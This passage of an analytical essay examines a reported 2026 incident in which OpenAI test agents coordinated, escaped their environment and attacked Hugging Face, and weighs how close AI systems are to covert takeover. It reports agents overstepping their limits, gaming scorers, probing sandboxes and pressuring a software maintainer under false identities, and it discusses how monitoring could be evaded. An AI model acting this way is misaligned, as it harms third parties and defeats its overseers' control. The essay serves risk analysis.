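The agents were also not very stealthy. OpenAI did not stop them until 19 July, but people had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and an internal team saw one of them doing it late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service that carried their messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests three days later, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood what the messages meant.

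People noticed errors at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face but did not investigate them far enough. OpenAI says its late-August monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It reached that conclusion in hindsight, after improving its monitoring with the incident in mind. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, the agents lasted as long as they did mainly because OpenAI was not watching these tests closely.

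The agents barely modelled people as opponents. Wijk and colleagues found that they often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but rarely and only weakly about avoiding detection by humans. After Hugging Face locked the agents out, one concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. On 19 July, the agents were, in Cotra's words, "really loud" as soon as they had administrator access, and this alerted OpenAI.

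Cotra doesn't think this shows a lack of ability. The same models give relationship advice and write poetry, so they know a good deal about people. She thinks the agents concentrated on the scorer because the paper described a scorer. If it had described human reviewers, the agents might have put the same effort into deceiving them, and she sees no reason that would have been harder than some of what they did.

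This is a reasonable explanation for why the agents didn't try, but it is weaker evidence that they would have succeeded. Someone who gives good advice about a difficult mother may still be bad at predicting what a security team will do next. A scorer is also easier to study than a team of investigators, who can change their methods once they suspect something. In March, METR had found agents weak at this kind of problem. Repeating the paper's test with human reviewers would settle the question directly, but OpenAI has cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers.

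The incident also did not show that agents could keep a rogue deployment going. OpenAI's staff had started these agents and knew they were running, though not what they were doing. Each agent had a fixed budget, and Cotra believes that during the period she studied, the agents lacked the access needed to start new agents. If one had found a way to do so, she expects it would have shared the method and the group would have used it.

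Some evidence points the other way. Patel cites Hugging Face's own report, which describes agents that could restart themselves across 11 of its machines, so the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. The agents were more robust than anything METR had thought likely in March, though the company did manage to remove them. The events at OpenAI between 13 and 19 July would be more informative, since they took place inside an AI company, but the independent investigation didn't cover them, and public knowledge of that week depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account.

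### How close was it?

Cotra wrote afterwards, in a post that Platformer quotes, that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the typical cheating of six months earlier, when one agent might edit a test so that its program passed. She was mostly judging the agents' inclinations, including how many take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious their unauthorised aims are, how far ahead they plan and how deceptive they are. She thought that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside their developer. She also expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

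In the scenario she fears, the hidden agents bring each new model into their group and weaken the company's security to protect themselves. Meanwhile the company hands over more and more of its research to AI systems, until the group controls how future models are made. By then governments and armed forces may depend on those models too.

The 50% is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. The remaining steps also differ from those the agents have completed. In July they showed that they would cooperate, break rules and attack real companies. The next step in Cotra's scenario is to hide for months from people who are looking for them, which the July agents hardly attempted. Her estimate would be more convincing if that step depended mainly on whether agents are inclined to hide, as she suspects.

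Sceptics object to how the incident has been framed. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering that could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of models with autonomy or intent helps the company avoid responsibility and make its products look powerful. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Recorded Future agrees with OpenAI that security managers should be alarmed, but for different reasons. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, criticises Patel's description of the agents as successive "AI civilisations".

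The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the failures that complicated, closely connected systems can be expected to produce. On this view, the incident can be explained by impossible tasks, a shared service with undiscovered flaws, and staff who each saw only part of what was happening, without assuming that the agents rebelled.

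Khlaaf is probably right that better isolation would have stopped the agents. Her point also makes the incident weaker evidence of stealth, because evading people who aren't looking requires little of it. But it doesn't weaken the evidence that the agents could break into computers and organise a large group, since they did both, whether or not "intent" is the right word for what drove them.

Better engineering protects people only if companies do it, and in July 2026 one of the leading developers missed warnings that its own staff had seen. Khlaaf's criticism and Cotra's alarm are compatible on this point. If keeping agents under control depends on basic precautions, agents with mediocre covert abilities may be dangerous wherever those precautions are missing.

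### Other incidents in 2026

In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the instructions told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' inclinations, but it hardly tests their ability to act covertly, since a model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hide.

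A test by AISI in July 2026 came closer to a contest between an AI and a person. Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident had held back from something similar. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. Mythos 5 did not hold back, and it needed some idea of what might make a maintainer give in. This is better evidence of modelling an opponent than almost anything the Hugging Face agents did. Still, pressuring a maintainer who suspects nothing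 is much easier than deceiving an investigator who is already suspicious.

When AISI replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may therefore have behaved better partly because they were better at recognising tests, an ability that would also help a system hide what it would do outside them.

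## How training for paid work improves abilities nobody pays for

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often, although no customer asks for this ability. This is an example of spillover, which occurs when an ability improves because a developer trained the model for something else. If spillover is strong, gains in programming and office work will lead to gains in covert and strategic abilities after some delay, but if it is weak, covert and strategic abilities could stay poor until someone trains them.

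### How spillover happens

The simplest cause is that different jobs require some of the same skills. An agent that updates customer records has to read web pages, keep accurate notes and notice when a form hasn't saved. An agent that rents servers for its own purposes has to do the same things. A developer that trains these skills for its customers therefore also improves part of an ability they didn't ask for.

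Small improvements at each step of a job can greatly raise the chance of finishing it. Suppose that a job nobody pays for has ten steps, that one failure ruins it, and that an agent gets each step right 60% of the time. It will finish the job 0.6% of the time. If training on paid work raises every step to 95%, the agent will finish 60% of the time, and anyone who tested only the complete job would think the ability had appeared suddenly. But steps that paid work doesn't cover can keep the success rate low. If the agent gets two of the ten steps right only 10% of the time each, it can't finish more than 1% of the time, even if it does the other eight perfectly.

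Agents also carry habits from one kind of work to another, such as trying a second method when the first fails. Reinforcement learning strengthens these habits when they occur in successful attempts. An agent trained only on spreadsheets might learn to double-check only spreadsheets, but if double-checking helps in hundreds of different environments, a general tendency to double-check is more useful than hundreds of separate rules. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for this process. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

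Agents seem to have become more persistent. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models up to 40 hours of computing time on each of several research problems. After the first 30 hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their results, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models often struggled to get much beyond their first solution and fell back on adjusting its settings. Better ideas could explain part of this difference, since persistence doesn't help an agent that has nothing new to try.

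*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the spread of habits with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In biology, the equation relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait goes with having more offspring. In training, reward takes the place of offspring. For a habit that each attempt either shows or doesn't, this comes down to

speed of spread ∝ *p*(1 − *p*)*d*,

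where *p* is the share of attempts that show the habit and *d* is how much more reward those attempts earn, on average, than the others. Suppose attempts with double-checking earn 0.3 more. If a tenth of attempts include it, the product is 0.027. If only one in a thousand does, the product is 0.0003, so the habit spreads about 90 times more slowly at first. The grader doesn't have to look for the habit, and the habit doesn't even have to help. It can spread merely because it tends to occur in the same attempts as good work.

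The researchers tested this in a small simulation. They kept the reward the same and varied only how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good performance. Traits spread if they correlated with high reward and faded if they correlated with low reward. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not spread or fade.

Real language models follow a similar pattern. *Trait Hitchhiking* also tests the equation on small language models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a related formula across 318 training runs. Beam's developers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours became much more or less common during training. They made better predictions by combining how common a behaviour was at the start with how much reward it brought.

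Reinforcement learning can therefore only strengthen behaviour that already appears, and much of that behaviour comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. That text includes security manuals, court reports of fraud, spies' memoirs and novels about conspirators. A model may be able to explain how embezzlers get caught long before it can run a business for a week. Training on paid work only has to make the model better at using this knowledge over a long job, not add to it.

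Finally, some changes improve nearly every ability at once. A larger model with better training data may reason better about contracts, computer programs and people's motives, although nobody can identify a single component skill that all three share. Psychologists have known for a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call what the tests have in common a general factor. Similarly, AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

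### What limits it

Training can also make a model narrower. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and derives that it can discourage a correct strategy. Training scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts. A correct method that is difficult and useful in only one field may score below average, so training gradually replaces it with something easier, such as brute calculation. This hinders specialised abilities more than habits like persistence, which work almost everywhere.

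Abilities that are hard to check, such as knowing when to wait six months before making a move, also get little practice.

A model gets little practice at keeping up a long deception if developers effectively penalise it for lying to the operator. But if they detect and penalise only clumsy lies, training could instead give the model more practice at deception, because skilful lies would still earn reward.

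### A simple model

Let *U* be a system's score on an ability that nobody pays for and *G* its general ability, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A simple model of spillover is

*U* = *a* + *bG* + *r*.

The constant *a* sets the starting level. The slope *b* is how many points the unpaid ability rises for each one-point rise in general ability. The remainder *r* covers anything specific to this ability, such as training aimed at it or penalties against it.

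Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover requires 20 more points of covert ability than the best systems have, and that general ability rises 10 points a year. If *b* is 0.4, covert ability rises 4 points a year and the shortfall closes in five years. If *b* is 0, the shortfall never closes, however much general ability rises.

| *b* (invented) | Years to close a 20-point shortfall if general ability rises 10 points a year | If it rises 20 points a year |
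|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | never | never |

The shortfall also depends on what people do. Suppose *b* is 0.4 and companies improve their monitoring, so that the level of stealth an agent needs rises by 2 points a year. The shortfall then takes ten years to close instead of five. If the level rises by 4 points a year, the shortfall never closes. If monitoring stays the same but penalties take one point a year off *r*, the shortfall takes nearly seven years to close. Training aimed directly at the ability closes the shortfall faster, and an intelligence service that paid for such training could close it quickly even if *b* were zero.

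A straight line is a simplification. In the job with ten steps, raising each step's success rate from 60% to 80% adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds about 49. An estimate of *b* from the first range would therefore be far too low for the second.

### Why test scores alone can't give the slope

AI models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on 12 tests, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.73 (1 would be a perfect correlation). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts that share at 90%, but covers only 19 models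 and five benchmarks.

A single factor still misses many differences between models. *The Rise and Fall of G* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a difficult test of general knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an analysis of 29 models, which found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one capability score, which predicts most benchmark results well, but it cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second component. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Claude models are often strong at programming but poor at vision and mathematics.

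All these analyses use ordinary benchmarks, which mostly measure abilities developers want to improve. They can't show whether stealth and skill at judging an opponent improve along with them. That would require testing many of the same models for those two skills.

Even a high correlation with such tests would not give *b*. Suppose developers double their spending on both programming and legal tasks every year. Each new model will be better at both, so the two scores will have a correlation close to 1, even if training on programming does nothing for legal work. Much of the correlation comes from release date alone. Comparing models released in the same month would help, but the scores could still be correlated because a rich company may train its model more heavily on everything.

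In a better test, the developer would train one copy of a model on paid work and give a second copy an equal amount of training on something irrelevant. If the first copy ended up 10 points ahead in general ability and 4 points ahead in covert ability, *b* would be 4/10, or 0.4. The developer would have to repeat this with different kinds of paid work, because training on software might greatly improve hacking without improving the ability to read people. The testers would also have to elicit each copy's best performance, because a change in willingness could otherwise look like a change in skill. Nobody could use the covert test to choose between training methods, because that would amount to training for it.

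Outsiders can already run a cruder version of this test. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the open model Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. That experiment studied what the model tries to do, but outsiders could use the same versions to measure an unpaid ability before and after the training. Olmo is far behind the leading models, so a low *b* for it would not be very reassuring.

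### Hacking as a by-product

Hacking is the most striking case of apparent spillover. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it first released only to a limited group of partners because of its skill at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a wider test on open-source software, the researchers graded crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten targets.

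Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," which they attribute to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. They point out that the improvements that help a model repair flaws also help it exploit them. We would expect this if the two tasks share component skills. An attack on a browser has many steps, so a moderate improvement in each could raise the number of successes from two to 181.

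Outside tests by AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to, but they can't show why it improved. The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests a different cause, that Anthropic trained the model seriously on this kind of work. That is an outsider's guess, and it contradicts the company's statement. But the word "explicitly" in that statement leaves room for related training. A developer could train a model heavily on finding and repairing crashes, which customers pay for, and truthfully say that it had not trained the model to attack.

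Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics had noticed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. We would expect two companies to reach similar scores within months of each other if hacking ability came with general progress, but also if both had trained for it.

Developers produced Mythos Preview's hacking skill while pursuing things customers want, whether it came from general progress or from training for defenders. The dispute over its source therefore matters much less for hacking than for predicting abilities such as staying hidden for months, which defenders have little reason to buy. Those abilities might improve in the same way if the hacking skill came from general progress, but they might not if it came from training on closely related tasks.

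Hacking is also an unusually favourable case for spillover. Carlini and colleagues explain that a standard tool can separate real memory faults from imaginary ones, and all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 reported were real. An agent looking for flaws can therefore try an idea and find out almost at once whether it works. An agent trying to deceive a suspicious investigator gets no such feedback, and the investigator may pretend to believe it.

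### Two tests of research taste

In AI research, we can compare abilities that are easy to check with abilities that are hard to check. Researchers use "taste" to mean judging which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. *TasteVal* measures only the choice and interpretation of experiments. It gives the model being tested a research problem and lets it propose experiments one after another. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments, so the tested model's score doesn't reward programming skill.

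Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for the eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the standard. Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

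Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that this trend may be a by-product of general progress, because developers may not yet be training for the skill directly. They also compared the trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability. This comparison gives close to a published estimate of *b*. Efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before the break in December 2025, and with every 4.6 points afterwards. A 10-point rise therefore used to multiply efficiency by about 1.6, and now multiplies it by about 4.5.

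Anyone who extrapolated the slope measured in November 2025 would have badly underestimated the models of 2026. But the estimate has the same weakness as every comparison across models, and if developers did start to train for this skill, part of the change belongs in *r*. The estimate also depends on the choice of score. In the same runs, the quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

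The second test concerns judgements that no program can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Almost all the models, including leading ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within two standard deviations of chance, so they may have done no better than guessing.

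Claude Opus 5 was slightly more efficient than the experts, at 1.12 times their standard, on the four *TasteVal* tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn report its result separately. On *TASTE*, it scored close to chance. For this model at least, skill at choosing experiments did not come with the judgement that safety researchers wanted.

The contrast is real but less clear than it looks. With 92 pairs, each model's score on *TASTE* is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test can hardly rank the models or show whether they are improving. Baig and colleagues also report that Fable 5 got 69% right on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, much worse than guessing. They found some evidence that models shown two answers to the same question give too much weight to how well each one answers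 it. If so, this is a specific flaw that a developer might correct fairly easily.

*TASTE* also uses a less firm standard than *TasteVal*, because it scores models by whether experts agree with them rather than by how their experiments turn out. The experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing their disagreements. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research people went on to publish. The agents fell well short, mostly because they chose different concrete approaches rather than different broad directions. This standard is similarly limited, since an approach that nobody published could still be good.

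*TasteVal* contains a more direct experiment on checkability. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn took away the scoring program and didn't tell the models how their work would be scored. Claude Opus 4.5's efficiency fell from 0.14 to 0.057 and Opus 5's from 1.12 to 0.54, a loss of a little over half for each. But Opus 5 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the scoring program and more than nine times as efficient without it. In terms of the simple model, removing the scoring program lowered *a* and left *b* about the same. With efficiency doubling every three months, a loss of this size sets a model back by only three or four months.

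This is weak evidence because it covers only two models and four tasks, and neither drop was statistically significant. The models also got around the difficulty by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often built good ones, using public data that resembled what it predicted the hidden test would contain. But an agent planning in secret can't easily build a test that resembles its developer's security team.

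Spillover seems strong where an agent can quickly find out how well it is doing, and uncertain elsewhere. This fits METR's finding in early 2026 that agents were much better at software projects than at strategic judgement or stealth. Training on one hard-to-check task may also not help much with others. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors argued that if such training transferred very well, models would probably be much stronger already, but also thought that a large collection of hard-to-check benchmarks would help developers find training methods that do transfer. Developers have good commercial reasons to look for such methods, because customers want advice on five-year plans.

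### Changes in what models try to do

Training for paid work can also change a model's inclinations. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. This result doesn't show whether they had become better at deceiving anyone. vigji tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3 and found no effect, so the effect may depend on the model or on how much reinforcement learning the model has had.

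Varied training may encourage this inclination for the same reason it encourages persistence. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, whereas a trick for spreadsheets helps only with spreadsheets. Apollo Research gives seeking reward as an example of a strategy that varied training should favour. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make thinking about reward dominant by the end, even if the model rarely does it at the start.

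This inclination could also make an agent better at predicting a human opponent, because an agent that often tries to guess what a grader will check is practising part of the same skill. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got this kind of practice when they spent days studying an imaginary scorer. How much of it would carry over to people is unknown.

Good inclinations can also spread from one task to another. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although advising someone else is a different task from behaving well oneself. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

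Such training could make a takeover much less likely without making a model less capable of one. It can also distort measurements of ability, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests will do badly on a test of covert skill. A model that has become more persistent will do better on the same test even if it is no more skilful, because it makes more attempts before giving up.

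## The argument that the gap will last, step by step

Weak spillover would not be enough to keep AI systems incapable of a takeover, because they might gain the missing abilities in some other way. Written out in full, the argument for a lasting gap has five premises:

1. A takeover requires certain abilities.
2. Customers do not pay for those abilities.
3. Developers do not directly train abilities that customers do not pay for.
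4. Spillover from other training is too weak to supply them.
5. Nothing else supplies them or makes them unnecessary.

If all five claims stay true of the same ability, AI systems will go on lacking something that a takeover requires. A reader can easily think of long-range planning when agreeing that a takeover requires certain abilities, and then of self-copying when agreeing that customers don't pay for them. But customers pay for a good deal of long-range planning, and two of the three routes to a takeover don't require self-copying.

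### Requirements, demand and spillover

The first premise is true of at least one ability, since all three routes require a system to carry out long plans despite obstacles.

The claim that customers do not pay for these abilities is most convincing for an AI's ability to hide from its own operator, which no ordinary customer wants. For most of the other abilities, customers already buy the same skill for use under different conditions, and armed forces or criminals may want what ordinary customers do not.

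Spillover is probably weakest where an agent can't find out whether its method worked, such as when it tries to deceive an investigator. But nobody has measured how much covert ability rises with general ability.

Covert action against the operator therefore fits the argument best. But even if AI systems never got any better at it, people could still hand them power by coming to depend on them.

### What developers train for their own use

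Developers have good reasons not to train abilities that earn nothing. The training takes computing power and staff time that a competitor would spend on paid work. A company that taught its models to evade oversight would also alarm regulators and many of its own employees.

But developers also use their own models, and they want things from them that few customers ask for. Patel (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was training one model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, such as settling a mathematical conjecture that had been open for decades. OpenAI was directly training persistence and teamwork well beyond what most office work requires, and both would help in a takeover.

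Patel also explains how this kind of training can go wrong. Developers sometimes set impossible tasks by accident, for example by forgetting to provide the internet access a task requires. A very persistent model may then try to break out of the sealed-off computer it is running on. If it gets out, finishes the task and receives a high score, the training has unintentionally rewarded the escape.

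Developers also want AI systems that can run research projects: choosing a direction, working on it for months and dropping it if it looks hopeless. Running such projects is good practice for long plans of any kind. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed METR's new open-ended tests of research skill and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Developers can train models to do better on tests like these, so strategic judgement may soon get much more direct training than it has had.

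The premise also has to hold for everyone who can train a capable model, including anyone who downloads one. A few million dollars might pay for a thousand training tasks in an ability with no market. A downloaded model would be some months behind the best. A great many people could afford this, and although most of them have no reason to do it, the premise fails if even one tries.

Only a fairly narrow version of the premise remains. Leading developers probably don't directly train their commercial models to hide from them or resist shutdown. A safety team might train a copy to act as the intruder in a test of the company's monitoring, but it would have strong reasons to keep that copy contained.

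### AI systems that do AI research

The last premise, that nothing else supplies the missing abilities, was much easier to believe when people did nearly all AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best public evidence of how far this has changed. A small team spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal performance data, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

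These estimates are rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

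Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why Anthropic's researchers must have become far more than twice as productive if progress really has doubled. Models improve because developers use more computing power and researchers find better methods, but AI assistance speeds up only the improvement in methods. Suppose computing and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units and computing still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two units and computing one, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast.

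Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, which gives

speed of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments).

If computing continues on its old trend, discovering methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because researchers make the easy discoveries first, then need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

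Kwa (2026) starts from different evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This is one METR researcher's opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

Faster research could close a gap without anyone intending it. In an invented example, a 20-point shortfall in covert ability closes in five years if general ability rises 10 points a year. If the yearly rise instead doubles each year, from 10 to 20 to 40, the shortfall closes in two and a half years.

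It could also close a gap on purpose. A company that wants better strategic advice might set thousands of AI researchers to work on training judgement that no program can grade, and they might succeed where a few dozen people had not. AI systems with aims of their own might also try to train the next model in an ability they lacked, but to do this secretly they would need some of the covert ability they are short of.

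How much skill agents would need to get something past people depends on how closely people check their work. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. If the researcher gets through what used to take 80 hours in an eight-hour day, and spends two of those eight hours checking what the agents did, each former hour of work gets 90 seconds of checking. An agent would not need much skill to get something past someone that busy, though other AI systems could do some of the checking.

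Faster research may not supply covert ability soon. METR measured the acceleration mainly on tasks with clear answers, and research that quickly raises programming scores may do little for an agent's understanding of a suspicious person. Faster research can also produce better monitoring, and the pace of research may slow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that a doubling without extra growth in computing rules out the view that scarce computing makes extra labour nearly useless, but he finds it plausible that a shortage of computing for experiments will start to matter later. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration.

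Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are less cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, the argument for a lasting gap can't rely for long on what human researchers choose to work on.

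### Doing without the missing ability

A system may also be able to make up for a missing ability with something it has plenty of, such as copies of itself. A developer can run thousands of copies at once. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents worked on the same attack, so they could try many approaches and replace any agent that ran out of budget.

Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She concludes that an AI system somewhat cleverer than a person would be no match for a whole society. But the same example suggests that a very large group of AI systems could do things that no single one of them could.

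Using more agents is a poor substitute for good judgement. A thousand agents can write a thousand plans, but one of them still has to pick the best. If it picks no better than chance, the chosen plan will be of average quality. Using more agents is an even worse substitute for stealth, because each extra agent gives people another chance to notice.

Speed may be a better substitute for stealth. Suppose investigators have a 2% chance each day of discovering a plan. A 100-day plan then stays secret 13% of the time, and a ten-day plan 82% of the time. Speed helps only if the risk depends on how many days pass, for example because staff review the logs once a day. If the risk depends on how many actions the agents take, hurrying does not help and may set off an alarm.

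A trusted position can make an ability unnecessary. An agent that administers the company's servers doesn't need to break into them, and an agent that runs the monitoring doesn't need to evade it. Grace stresses that a person's power depends heavily on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and that people may choose not to treat AI systems this way. She also thinks employers will prefer people using simple tools for work that requires trust, as long as nobody can verify what an AI system is trying to do. This reluctance does limit AI systems' power, but only where employers act on it, and the agents in many offices already have access to email, code and payments.

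Finally, agents might learn a missing ability on the job. Barak and Edelman gave a reason to expect little from this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million tokens a year (a token is a word or part of a word), while a model trains on about a trillion. At that rate, the worker would need about half a million years to read as much as the model trains on, so a year on the job should add very little.

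However, even a few well-chosen facts can make a big difference. The agents on the July message board learned within hours how to work out any flag, and a newcomer could read the method in a minute. Cotra expects robots to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error, but trial and error is much less useful against a security team, which may shut the agent down after its first mistake.

### Earlier arguments of this kind

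Long before companies sold agents, people argued about whether market forces would keep AI manageable. Much of the debate was about whether customers would want agents or be satisfied with tools that answer a question and stop.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of comprehensive AI services. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could improve very quickly without any single system having broad aims of its own. He also argued that developers could prevent AI systems from colluding, partly by making them different from one another.

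The essayist Gwern Branwen had in effect answered this three years earlier, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a tool which only gives advice has to wait for a person to act, so a firm that lets the system act will be faster and cheaper. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and calculations can learn more from the same resources.

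Branwen was right about the market, since developers now sell agents and use them for their own research. Drexler's account still describes much of how developers use them, since most agents work on a limited task with a fixed budget. OpenAI's security test in July 2026 consisted of small, separate jobs of this kind. It went wrong because OpenAI failed to keep the agents apart, and nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model. So the incident is evidence that limits on each job aren't enough to protect people, but it hardly tests Drexler's proposal to use systems that differ from one another.

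In a related argument from August 2022, Grace wrote that people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so they have little reason to pay for AI systems that do. She also argued that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, and that AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest tools. She thought agents would have their clearest advantage in fast-moving situations, while people with tools might keep up on large, important tasks such as advanced science.

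Her point about employers has held up well, and it is close to how OpenAI now describes the behaviour it wants. Her suggestion about science looks weaker, since agents have moved quickly into AI research. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied that existing work had already dealt with her objections, or that a slightly different version of the case for risk avoided them. Most of her list concerns what AI systems will aim at, and would make a takeover less likely even if there were no gap in ability.

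Barak and Edelman's argument addresses ability more directly. They accepted that AI would surpass people in many fields, including hacking and software engineering, but doubted that it would have much advantage in long-term strategy. Longer plans depend more on chance and on other people's reactions, so extra intelligence helps less. Similarly, beyond a certain number of days, the best weather model does no better than the seasonal average.

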